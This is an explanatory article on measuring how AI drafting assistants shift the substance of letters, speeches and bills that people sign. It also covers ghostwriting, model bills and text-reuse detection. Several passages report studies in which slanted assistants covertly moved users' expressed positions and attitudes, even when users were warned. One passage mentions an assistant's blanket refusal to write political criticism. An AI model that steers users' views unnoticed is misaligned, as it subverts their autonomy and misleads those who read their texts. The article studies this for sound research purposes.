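# Measuring how much AI drafting assistants steer the substance of what their users endorse

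## Background: signing text that someone else wrote

A drafting assistant is an AI system that writes, completes or revises text that a person then presents as their own. The endorsed text is the final version that the person accepts, signs or sends, whoever wrote it. Its substance is the positions, reasons, topics and strength of commitment it conveys. An assistant can polish the text without changing its substance, or it can change the substance, with or without the signer noticing. Telling these cases apart is a measurement problem, and political scientists faced a version of it long before chatbots because politicians have always signed much text they did not write.

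### Ghostwriters and model bills

A ghostwriter writes text for another person to present as their own. In a legislature, the ghostwriter is usually an aide but sometimes a lobbyist. In November 2009, during the US House debate on overhauling health care, lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech wrote one statement for Democrats and another for Republicans. They asked members to enter these in the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings. Pear (2009), reporting for the *New York Times*, found from the lobbyists' emails that they had written all or part of the statements of more than a dozen members. Genentech estimated that 42 members, 22 Republicans and 20 Democrats, had picked up some of its talking points.

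The members obtained the same wording in different ways. Bill Pascrell of New Jersey said his aides had supplied the text and he had been unaware of its source. Robert Brady's chief of staff asked the lobbyist for a draft and changed a couple of words. A spokesman for Phil Hare of Illinois told Pear that Genentech's parent company, Roche, had drafted part of Hare's statement, and added, "It is something he agrees with." Influence is hard to measure in a case like Hare's, because the printed statement would read the same whether he already held that view on biotechnology jobs or got it from the company's draft.

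Interest groups write bills for legislators, much as ghostwriters write speeches for speakers. These ready-made bills are called model bills, and a well-known source is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which promotes pro-business legislation across the American states. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from one business lobbying group with the bills of every state from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from those proposals.

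Hertel-Fernandez (2014) argued in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* that legislators rely on bills drafted by business lobbies when they lack the time and resources to write their own, and especially when they already sympathize with business. Data on ALEC's model bills strongly supported this account. Because a legislator who copies a pro-business bill may already have wanted one, a count of copied bills can overstate how much the lobby changed legislators' positions.

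Legislators are short of time and help. Noveck (2025), in written testimony to the House, reported that congressional committee staff was roughly 40 percent below its 1980 level, and that the in-house expertise of Congress's research, audit and budget agencies was 45 percent below that of the mid-1970s. State legislatures often have far less help. The head of South Dakota's research council told Hult (2026), in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*, that the state has the smallest legislative staff in the country. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, quotes Vermont representative Monique Priestley, who points out that legislators there and in many other states have neither offices nor paid staff.

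### Agency loss

Delegating a draft risks what political scientists call agency loss, the gap between what a principal wants and what a delegate produces. Here the principal is the legislator and the delegate is whoever writes the text. Bad faith can cause agency loss, and so can an oversight. Suppose a member wants a federal program to reach the whole country, but the drafter defines "state" as the 50 states. That definition excludes Washington DC and the tribal nations, and the member may sign without having decided to exclude them. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, The Next Web's account of August 2026 reporting by Politico, mentions this drafting hazard.

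Talking before writing once gave Congress a good defense against this sort of slip. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the method of Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members and staff might begin by settling the policy in outline. Hussey then questioned the staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives. He and a colleague wrote statutory language only after that. The questions made the principal's wishes explicit before there was any text to defer to.

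That order weakened in the mid-1990s, when the House's tax-writing committee began requiring legislative language before considering a proposal. Over time, more proposals also came from outside groups. A member who starts from a finished draft reacts to choices that someone else has made, and many of those choices are too small to notice easily.

### What a language model does with a draft

Today's drafting assistants run on language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it has produced a letter or a bill. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further, partly on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that it follows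 instructions and responds in a particular manner. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are chatbots built on such models.

Both stages of training affect which considerations come first in a draft, how strongly they are worded, and what the model declines to write. A draft can therefore favor one position even if nobody programmed that opinion into the model. For example, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that because models learn from existing laws, a legislator who wants to break with past practice may get a draft that conforms to it.

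A model can contribute to a text at three points. It can suggest the next few words as a person types, which the person accepts or ignores. Many email programs and phone keyboards do this. It can also write a whole draft from notes or a one-line request. Scott Odenbach, a South Dakota state representative, told Hult that he had asked Grok for first drafts of bills, though he could not recall which ones. Finally, a model can revise a draft that the person has finished. Odenbach's colleague Kent Roe runs all his own drafts through Grok, though he does not have it write bills from scratch. He also ran a property tax bill through it for John Hughes, a lawyer who had drafted the bill but does not specialize in property tax. Hughes told the committee that rejected the bill, "It even makes me sound like I think perhaps I might make sense."

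These uses differ in how much of the content the model supplies. When it drafts from notes, it has to fill in whatever they leave out, and short notes leave out nearly everything except the conclusion. Word suggestions add much less text, but they appear while the writer is still forming a thought. Revision starts from a draft the person wrote unaided, which gives researchers a useful record of what the person meant to say. But even a light edit can reverse the meaning. In Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*, the legislature's chief information technology officer, Altaf Uddin, warns that adding or dropping a single "not" can change how people interpret a bill.

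### Chatbots in Congress and the statehouses

In the summer of 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, filed an amendment to the annual defense bill. The accompanying summary opened with a garbled line containing a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:" because a staffer had pasted in a chatbot's entire answer. "Most staff use it," Luna wrote. She later said that AI had produced the summary but not the amendment.

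*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post article based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, supports Luna's claim that the practice is common, but does not confirm the exact share. Staff use chatbots for speeches, news releases, constituent mail, hearing questions and amendments. One Democratic office has been exploring whether to give a chatbot its member's past statements so that it can write in the member's voice. The House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and offices now use about half of them. House guidance forbids staff to finalize legislation with AI but allows them to start it that way. Most of the people interviewed did not know the rules, and none could name a case of enforcement.

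Some groups have moved beyond general chatbots to purpose-built tools. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the Republican Study Committee, a caucus of House conservatives, prepared a budget proposal with the help of a tool designed to generate legislative text that complies with the Senate's rules for budget bills.

Much of this text ends up at the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' proposals into bills. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. According to The Next Web's account of that reporting, congressional staff and outside groups both send in drafts written by Claude and ChatGPT, and one source complained that repairing such a draft takes the lawyers longer than writing a new one. Some of the faults are clerical, such as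 citations to the wrong statute, but others affect the substance. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, doubts that AI can choose between four different policies by telling whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant.

The 72 percent rise in requests now in circulation comes from *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025). Burke's office received 5,623 requests in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, against 3,271 in the same period of the previous Congress. He did not attribute the rise to AI. Over the first 13 months the increase was only 5.7 percent, as The Next Web notes from his March 2026 testimony. In that testimony he wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload," which suggests that he expected a burden but had not yet measured it. Because the request figures do not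 separate AI drafts from the rest, the case for a heavy load of faulty AI drafts rests on interviews with people close to the office, who are well placed to know. Politico also reported that no bill put to a vote in either chamber had turned out to be entirely the work of AI.

Burke told the House in 2025 that the office had opened its first "formatting only" track, for clients who bring their own text and want no legal review. The track saves time, but it also lets a member introduce a chatbot's draft without any lawyer having asked, as Hussey would have, what the member was trying to do.

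State legislators turn to chatbots for much the same reasons that Hertel-Fernandez gave for model bills. The Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days in February 2026, and Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democratic representative who avoids chatbots herself, told Kansas News Service that many colleagues "have no other choice." Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator without full-time staff, uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and bills. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered an anonymous poll in March 2026 use AI in their legislative work, though keener users may have been more likely to respond. A survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that the share of legislative staff using AI nationally rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 44 percent in 2025. The conference's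 Will Clark, quoted in State of the Art, a newsletter on AI in government, said the true number is probably higher because some users will not admit to it.

### What a signature leaves open

In December 2026 Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment that would invalidate any law if AI had replaced human decisions in making it. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) notes that Krell did not explain how anyone would determine this. A signature shows that a person accepted a text, but not whose position the text expresses. Researchers have begun to estimate how much machine-written text the Congressional Record contains, but knowing that a machine wrote the words would not be enough to show whose position they express either. Hare's spokesman conceded that a company wrote part of his statement, but that did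 not settle whose view it was.

Steering is the difference in substance between what a person endorses with the assistant and what they would have endorsed without it, whether or not anyone intended that difference. Researchers can observe what the person endorsed with the assistant, but they need a proxy for what the person would have endorsed without it.

Research on lobbyists and aides provides much of the method, including ways to find copied bills, but an assistant differs from other ghostwriters, partly because it writes for far more people. A speechwriter serves one office, and Genentech estimated that 42 members used some of its lobbyists' talking points, while a popular assistant serves millions of people at once. The quirks of several hundred aides will partly cancel out across several hundred offices, but a bias in a shared assistant pushes all its users' texts the same way, perhaps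 by too little for any one signer to notice. One visible example is that Copilot in the House refuses to write criticism of parties or politicians, whichever office is using it.

The other difference is that people pick a chatbot because it is fast or because their employer has paid for it, not for its views. Luna prefers Grok but was content to let her staffer use Claude, which he prefers. By contrast, a member chooses an aide partly for shared convictions and can dismiss one who drifts from them, and an ALEC bill comes from an organization whose aims are public knowledge. Priestley told McQue that she worries about AI companies tilting their models' output on bills that would regulate the companies, although a chatbot did give her evidence of AI's harms when she asked about them. She also sees a risk in chatbots validating whatever their users already think. A legislator building a case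 for a bill could then end up with a text that takes her original side more firmly than she would have alone.

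## Deciding what to measure

To put steering in numbers, let S be a rule that scores the substance of a text, say from 0 for complete opposition to a bill to 100 for complete support. For person i:

steering of person i = S(text endorsed with the assistant) − S(text endorsed without it)

If a senator signs a letter that scores 75, and without the assistant she would have signed one that scores 60, the assistant steered her by +15. Nobody can observe the 60, because she produced the letter only once, with the assistant. Statisticians call the two letters her potential outcomes. Every method of measuring steering estimates the unobserved one.

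"Without it" also needs defining. A legislator without a chatbot might write the letter herself, but she might also give it to an aide, sign a lobbyist's draft or send nothing. Co-writing experiments usually compare using the assistant with writing alone. That comparison suits a citizen writing to a newspaper better than a member of Congress, who would often have someone else draft the letter.

### Scoring a text

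Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) give the formal basis for S in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*. They call a rule like S a codebook function, after the written instructions that tell human coders how to sort documents, and they stress that no single codebook is correct. Suppose two letters support the same bill, one because of court costs and the other because of wrongful detention. They would score the same on position but very differently on topic. A researcher can still check whether a score is labelled accurately by reading the texts it ranks high and low.

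In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), participants wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that the experimenters had slanted to one side. Crowd workers then labeled each sentence as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Workers who labeled the same sentence agreed 84.1 percent of the time, so even these simple labels left some noise in the scores.

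When the researcher chooses the measure also matters. Suppose a researcher reads all the letters, notices that the assisted ones mention jobs more often, and only then builds a score for mentions of jobs. Texts differ in so many ways that some difference between the groups will appear by chance. Less obviously, the score of one person's letter now depends on who else received the assistant, because that determined which difference the researcher noticed. Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the texts at random, developing the score on one part and estimating the effect on the other. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) proposes learning the feature to measure from the contrast between the two conditions. This suits a researcher who does not know in advance what an assistant changes, but someone must still work out what the learned feature means.

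### Four outcomes that can move separately

An expressed shift is a change in the position that the endorsed text conveys. The position that readers infer can move by a different amount, because readers judge a writer by more than the stated position. For example, fluent prose may make a hesitant supporter seem certain. Coders measure the expressed shift by applying fixed rules to sentences, as in the social media experiment. To measure the shift in what readers infer, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked ordinary readers how they perceived the writer. The readers did not know who or what had produced each paragraph.

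An attitude shift is a change in the opinion a person reports after writing. Jakesch and colleagues measured this by asking participants, "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" They separated the question from the writing task to reduce the risk that participants would give the answer they thought the experimenters wanted.

A topic shift is a change in which considerations the person writes about. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions with a slanted assistant and interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions to them. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. They liken this to agenda-setting, the power to influence what people think about.

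An expressed shift can occur without an attitude shift, and vice versa. A legislator who mildly favors a bail bill asks for a speech and gets a draft that calls the bill urgent. She reads it out because she has no time to change it, but her own opinion of the bill stays the same. Her colleague rejects every suggestion and sends the letter he had planned, but he remembers a rejected sentence about wrongful detention, and a week later he favors the bill more than before.

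An experiment led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University came close to the colleague's case. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that attitudes moved toward the assistant's side even among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of its words. A count of accepted words would therefore miss some influence. These participants' essays may also have been affected, since they may have put the suggested ideas in their own words.

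### How an average hides movement

Once researchers have chosen an outcome, they can summarize it across people in several ways. The average shift keeps the sign of each person's change, so movements in opposite directions cancel. The average absolute shift ignores the signs and gives the typical distance moved. Loss of variety is a fall in the spread of the scores. Researchers often measure spread by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. The table gives invented scores for five writers on a 0–100 scale of support for a bill, first without an assistant and then with each of three imaginary ones.

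| Writer | No assistant | Moderating assistant | Polarizing assistant | Scrambling assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Ben | 30 | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Carla | 45 | 50 | 40 | 75 |
| Dev | 75 | 60 | 95 | 90 |
| Ewa | 90 | 70 | 100 | 45 |
| Average shift | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute shift | – | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Standard deviation | 29 | 14 | 41 | 29 |

Each assistant shifts every writer's score, but the shifts average to zero. The moderating assistant halves the spread of scores, and the polarizing one widens it. The scrambling assistant shifts individuals the most, but it only redistributes the same five scores among them. A researcher who compared large groups writing with and without it would find no difference, even though Ewa, a strong supporter of the bill, had signed a text that leans against it.

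*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) found that when models wrote arguments from a stated stance, moderate agreement and moderate disagreement both tended to become stronger. An average across the two sides would partly hide these shifts because they go in opposite directions.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that even a randomized experiment generally cannot reveal how many people a change harmed, but that it can set limits on the number. Suppose half of all legislators endorse a bill when they write with an assistant, and half do when they write without one. The share whom the assistant turned from support to opposition could be anything from zero to 50 percent. Background information narrows the range. If there are two parties of equal size, and 90 percent of one and 10 percent of the other endorse the bill in both conditions, the share can be at most 10 percent, because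 only 10 percent of the first party oppose the bill with the assistant and only 10 percent of the second support it without the assistant.

Getting both texts from the same person shows an assistant's influence more directly. Röttger and colleagues had each writer compose a paragraph alone and then edit an AI draft on the same proposition until it reflected their opinion. But these writers had already thought the matter through, so the draft had less room to shape their views than it would with someone who had not yet written anything. Absolute shifts also need a correction for noise. If readers' scores vary by a few points, the average absolute shift will be above zero even for an assistant that changes nothing, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative errors from canceling. Comparing two unaided paragraphs by the same person would show how much shift to expect from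 noise alone.

The same experiment found both an average shift and a loss of variety. Readers rated how confident each writer seemed, and the standard deviation of those ratings fell from 24.1 for the writers' own paragraphs to 20.5 for the assisted ones. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points, while those who had already seemed confident gained 2.6. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since a paragraph with a very low score was often rated by harsh readers and would score higher with new ones, but this would not narrow the overall spread.

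### Three baselines

The person's unaided text is the most natural baseline, because it contains everything that counts as substance, including reasons and topics. But it can be misleading when writing is hard. Someone who feels strongly but struggles to write may produce a paragraph that sounds lukewarm, and someone in a hurry may leave out her best reason. If an assistant then states either person's view accurately, the difference from the unaided text looks like steering.

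People can rate their opinion numerically without any skill at prose. Röttger and colleagues collected ratings on a 0–100 scale before any writing began. Dolan reports that the researchers in Williams-Ceci's second experiment recorded opinions weeks ahead. This delay makes it harder for participants to remember an answer and stick to it. But two people can both answer 80 for opposite reasons, so a rating cannot reveal a topic shift. Röttger's team also collected reasons in bullet points, which helps with that problem. People also give ratings before they have thought much. A writer may answer 80, discover while composing that her case is weak, and sign a text that scores 60. A researcher with only the rating to compare against would wrongly attribute her change of mind to the assistant. A control group that writes unaided guards against this mistake, because its members will also discover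 weaknesses in their case as they write.

The third baseline is the view that the person would hold after reflection. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, specifies "semi-ideal" conditions for this, in which the person has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to consider it. Tarsney does not require her to reason well, because somebody else would then have to judge what good reasoning is. Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move her further from the belief she would endorse under those conditions. Suppose she thinks a claim is 40 percent likely and would settle on 60 percent after reflection. A draft that lowers her estimate to 30 percent misleads her, and so does one that raises it to 90 percent, because both leave her further from 60 percent than she was before.

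Testing a model this way means comparing people's views before they use it, after they use it and after reflection. Tarsney expects that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. Whoever chooses the information people reflect on can also bias the result. And people's views after reflection can be the wrong baseline for text they endorse now. A voter might send her representative a letter that matches what she would conclude after a month of study but not what she thinks today, which would mislead the representative about her current views.

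### Correction or distortion

A difference between a writer's own paragraph and the assistant's draft is not necessarily a distortion, because an unaided paragraph can understate the writer's view. For example, a writer might rate her support for a bail bill at 80, while readers place her own paragraph at 60 and the assistant's draft, which she signs, at 78. The assistant steered her by +18 relative to her paragraph, but it reduced the error relative to her rating from 20 points to 2, so the change was a correction. If she had rated her support at 60, the same two texts would show an 18-point distortion. If she had rated it at 80 and readers had placed the draft at 95, the draft would have corrected the 20-point understatement but overstated her view by 15 points.

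This test assumes that writers and readers use the scale in the same way. Readers may hesitate to place a stranger near either end, so they may rate a paragraph at 65 when its writer puts herself at 80, even if it states her view perfectly. Drafts that exaggerate her view would then look like corrections, because they would bring readers' ratings closer to her own. One way to check for this is to ask writers to rate their own paragraphs on the readers' scale.

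There is evidence for both interpretations. Writers often prefer the AI draft, and many of those who preferred it in Röttger's experiment said that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did, as we would expect if the assistant were correcting them. But Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident they were, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This comparison deserves more weight because writers can easily mistake polish for accuracy. However, it describes the writers as a group, and the AI may have stated many individuals' views better than they could have alone.

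### When influence is objectionable

Steering is a quantity and carries no blame in itself. Scholars who study manipulation disagree about what would make it objectionable.

One answer is that the person does not notice the influence. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) similarly treats a lack of transparency as harmful in itself, on the grounds that it always circumvents rational decision-making. Co-writing fits this description fairly well. The writers Bhat and colleagues studied did not notice the assistant's influence and felt in full control because they could, in principle, edit anything. In Williams-Ceci's experiments, roughly three-quarters of the participants who had AI support called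 the slanted suggestions "reasonable and balanced," according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Tarsney replies that manipulation need not be secret, since advertisements can manipulate people who know what advertisements are for. The abstract of Williams-Ceci's study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, supports this reply by reporting that warning participants about the bias did not reduce its effect. Warned participants might still have missed the influence as it happened, but disclosure did not solve the problem. *Autonomy and online manipulation* also raises the conceptual objection that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to test for it separately.

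Another answer is that influence is objectionable when the person does not want it. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to rate the acceptability of various effects of AI assistance from 0 to 100. On average, writers gave 80.8 to making their writing clearer and 35.0 to making their political stance seem more extreme. A researcher using this criterion can count only the shifts that writers reject. But the same writers routinely approved drafts that made them seem more extreme. They may have missed the change, in which case they clearly got something they did not want, or they may have accepted it in exchange for clearer prose, in which case that is not obvious.

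The remaining complaint concerns the public more than the individual writer. Small shifts in one direction, even welcome ones, can add up to decide a vote. Mor Naaman, who co-wrote both the social media experiment and Williams-Ceci's, told Science News that flipping an election takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania." The average shift is the right measure for this complaint, because shifts that cancel out do not change the result.

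Defenders of drafting assistants can answer that good editors change minds too. An editor who asks whether the facts support a paragraph may leave the writer with a different opinion, and the writer may well be grateful. Ward Hussey's questions to congressional staff about consequences and alternatives invited such changes of mind. Tarsney's standard allows this kind of help if people arrive at beliefs they would endorse on informed reflection, even by trusting a reliable source. The comparison with editors is a good reason not to treat all steering as harm. It is a weaker defense of a draft that changes the writer's position without raising the question, since a good editor points out such a change and explains it.

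Tarsney also argues that AI should meet stricter standards than people do. People tolerate mild deception from one another because they expect it and can allow for it, and because their abilities are roughly equal. Users can't depend on either safeguard with AI, because it is unfamiliar and may argue better than they do.

However, the direction in which an assistant moves its users does not by itself show bias. If well-informed people tend to reach the same conclusion about a bill, an assistant that supplies good information will push most of its users toward that conclusion. To distinguish this from bias, researchers need at least a rough version of the reflective baseline. They could give a sample of users the best material from both sides and time to consider it, then check whether those users reach the conclusion the assistant moved them toward.

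## Finding copied wording

The clearest sign that someone else contributed to a signed text is that it contains their words. Text reuse occurs when two documents share the same or nearly the same word sequences, which researchers take as evidence that one drew on the other. Plagiarism software detects it in student essays, and political scientists look for it in bills. The political scientists start with a collection of possible sources. A fast search picks out the pairs of texts worth comparing, a slower program aligns each pair and scores the match, and people read a sample of the results to decide what score should count as copying. The researchers also have to discount the stock legal phrases that appear in nearly every bill.

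### Collecting sources and narrowing the search

A search can find only the sources that someone has collected, and interest groups often keep their model bills private. For a dissertation on ALEC, Hertel-Fernandez (2016, *Whose Bills?*) gathered close to 1,000 of its proposals from a watchdog group's leaks, state legislative libraries and archives, including an archive of tobacco industry papers. He added 312 bills from two liberal groups so that his software could learn what other groups' model bills look like.

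Reporters at USA Today and the Arizona Republic spent two years on a similar investigation. The Center for Public Integrity, which worked with them, says a dozen statehouse reporters looked for model bills by searching groups' websites and news coverage and interviewing lobbyists and lawmakers. They found more than 2,100, but the list was far from complete.

The next problem is the number of comparisons. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, studied every bill introduced in the US Congress of 2009–10. They split the bills into 119,704 sections, which make about 7.2 billion possible pairs. They kept only pairs that shared at least five different ten-word sequences, so a single shared passage of 14 words would be enough. They also ignored any sequence that occurred more than 100 times, since it was unlikely to express a particular policy.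 This left about 1.6 million pairs.

The *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, which Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) fellows built to trace state bills, uses a search engine to choose which documents to compare. The search engine holds more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 model bills. For each new document, it finds the 100 most similar ones, and only those go on to the slower comparison. DSSG estimated that comparing everything in full could take thousands of years.

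The fast search also limits what the slower comparison can find. Someone who rewrites a model bill thoroughly will leave no ten-word sequence intact, so a filter like Wilkerson's will discard the pair before the slower comparison. A search engine that ranks documents by their vocabulary is less likely to miss a rewritten bill, but it still can.

### Aligning two passages

Both projects compare the remaining pairs with the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 for matching genetic sequences. The algorithm finds the stretch of one text that best matches a stretch of the other. It allows for small differences, such as an inserted word, but lowers the score for them. DSSG's version adds 2 points when two words match and subtracts 1 when they differ or when one text has a word that the other lacks.

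The program fills in a grid, with the words of the first text down the side and the words of the second along the top. Let H(i, j) be the score of the best alignment that ends at word i of the first text and word j of the second. Then:

H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j), H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1 }

Here s(i, j) is +2 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ, and H is 0 along the outer edges of the grid. The second option in the braces pairs the two words, the third skips a word of the first text, and the fourth skips a word of the second. The 0 lets the program drop an alignment whose score has fallen to zero and start again, so it can find a copied paragraph inside an otherwise unrelated bill. The score for the two texts is the highest number in the grid. The program traces back from that cell to recover the matching passage.

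Two versions of a self-defense rule might read "a person may use deadly force if he reasonably believes" and "a person may use force if she reasonably believes." The best alignment matches every word except "deadly," which the second version omits, and "he," which it replaces with "she."

| First text | Second text | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | +2 | 2 |
| person | person | +2 | 4 |
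| may | may | +2 | 6 |
| use | use | +2 | 8 |
| deadly | (gap) | −1 | 7 |
| force | force | +2 | 9 |
| if | if | +2 | 11 |
| he | she | −1 | 10 |
| reasonably | reasonably | +2 | 12 |
| believes | believes | +2 | 14 |

The fifth row shows how the program chooses a score. In the cell for "deadly" and "use," starting afresh would give 0, pairing the two words would give 4, skipping "deadly" would give 7, and skipping "use" would give 3. The program keeps the highest score, 7. The final score of 14 is high for texts this short, since the second text would score only 18 against an exact copy.

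Comparing the first text with a paraphrase, "anyone may respond with lethal force when they believe it is needed," lowers the score to 2. The two sentences share only "may" and "force," and the words between them subtract 3 points, so joining the two matches would give 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. A single matching word scores higher, at 2. Any two sentences with one word in common can score 2, so the algorithm cannot distinguish this paraphrase from an unrelated sentence that contains "may."

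An alignment score has the opposite problem with small words that matter, because it measures shared wording, and a text can keep nearly all of another's wording while reversing its substance. If the second text read "a person may not use force if she reasonably believes," it would forbid what the first text allows but still score 13. This is the problem Altaf Uddin warned about with a stray "not."

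Wilkerson and colleagues used a variant that compares individual characters and deducts 5 points for opening a gap but half a point for each further character in it. Someone who inserts a clause into a borrowed provision has made one change, so it makes sense to deduct mainly for the insertion and only a little for its length.

### Comparing vocabulary instead

Cosine similarity is a simpler measure that ignores word order. It counts how often each word appears in each text and compares the two sets of counts. If x and y are a word's counts in the first and second text, then:

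cosine similarity = Σxy / (√Σx² × √Σy²)

where each sum runs over all the words. The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. The two self-defense rules contain ten and nine different words and share eight of them, so their similarity is 8 / √(10 × 9), or 0.84. The first rule and the paraphrase share two words, which gives 2 / √(10 × 12), or 0.18.

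Ignoring word order can hide important differences in legal text. "The tenant may sue the landlord" and "the landlord may sue the tenant" have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, although they give the right to opposite parties. Alignment scores them 7 out of a possible 12, so it detects some difference.

Cosine similarity also usually compares whole documents. As DSSG points out, one page written by a lobbyist will barely change the overall vocabulary of a 900-page bill, whereas alignment can find that page and display it. This matters less for short laws on a single subject, and cosine similarity is much faster to compute.

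### Boilerplate and cutoffs

Most of the wording that bills share has nothing to do with their policies. Bills use stock text, called boilerplate, to open with an enacting formula, set up commissions and require reports. Two members of Wilkerson's team and a graduate research assistant read 3,400 of the higher-scoring matches for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, and judged that only about 16 percent contained a shared policy idea. Boilerplate was the largest category. The team used these judgments to train a program to recognize and remove boilerplate.

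Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, avoided the hand labeling. They compared each matching passage with 1,000 others drawn at random and reduced its score according to how much it resembled them:

adjusted score = alignment score × (1 − average cosine similarity to the random passages)

A match that scores 100 would drop to 40 if its average similarity to the random passages were 0.6, and to 90 if it were 0.1. The method therefore discounts boilerplate in proportion to how common it is. This suits a phrase such as a standard exemption for small firms, which is common in bills but still part of the policy.

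The researcher then chooses a cutoff. A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but misses more copies. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are real matches, and recall is the share of real matches that the method flags. With a cutoff of 1,046 points, Wilkerson and colleagues had a recall of 97.3 percent and a precision of 65 percent. Most of the false alarms were boilerplate that the program had failed to recognize, and the team labeled another 2,000 matches to improve the program.

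The recall figure is less impressive than it looks because it counts only visibly copied ideas. The readers saw only pairs that had already passed the ten-word filter, so the sample excluded ideas that had moved from one bill to another in new words.

A cutoff from one system can't be applied directly to another, because one may score matching characters and the other matching words. At 2 points per character, a score of 1,046 requires at least 523 matching characters, or roughly 90 words. DSSG found that scores above 100 gave a decent set of matches, and at 2 points per word that takes at least 50 matching words. The point values can also be changed. Linder and colleagues report that the tool's developers tested different settings against 165 bills that experts had labeled by hand, and got the best results with +3 for a match, −2 for a mismatch and −3 for a gap. With those settings, the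 two self-defense rules would score 19 instead of 14.

The newspaper investigation shows how much the cutoff can affect the count. Its software compared the 2,100 model bills with nearly a million pieces of legislation, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018. It scored each pair from 0 to 100 based on the longest passage they shared and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more, and found about 10,000 copies. According to the Center for Public Integrity, another 10,000 or so below the cutoff were probably copies too, but reproduced less of the model bill's text. The cautious cutoff protected the newspapers from accusing a legislator unfairly, but it also roughly halved their estimate of how common copying is.

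### What the searches found

The Affordable Care Act had almost no legislative history, because the Senate had inserted the whole reform into a six-page House bill about mortgages for service members. Wilkerson and colleagues reconstructed some of that history by comparing the act with earlier bills. They matched 312 of its 432 substantive sections to sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching House bills and 22 percent of the Senate ones, although every Republican in Congress opposed the act.

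One of the matches was a rule requiring large employers to give nursing mothers time and a private place to express milk. The rule came from identical bills by Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney. Few matches have such good supporting evidence. On her website, Maloney celebrated the passage of "a provision of our bill" within the larger law.

*The Legislative Influence Detector* (Burgess, Giraudy and colleagues, 2016) reported 45,405 instances of one state bill reusing another's text and 14,137 of a state bill reusing a model bill's. An instance is a match between two documents, so a single bill can account for several. The tool's best match for a 2015 Wisconsin bill banning most abortions after the 19th week of pregnancy was a 2012 Louisiana bill. In DSSG's side-by-side comparison, most of the differences are misspellings or formatting, such as "16" for "sixteen."

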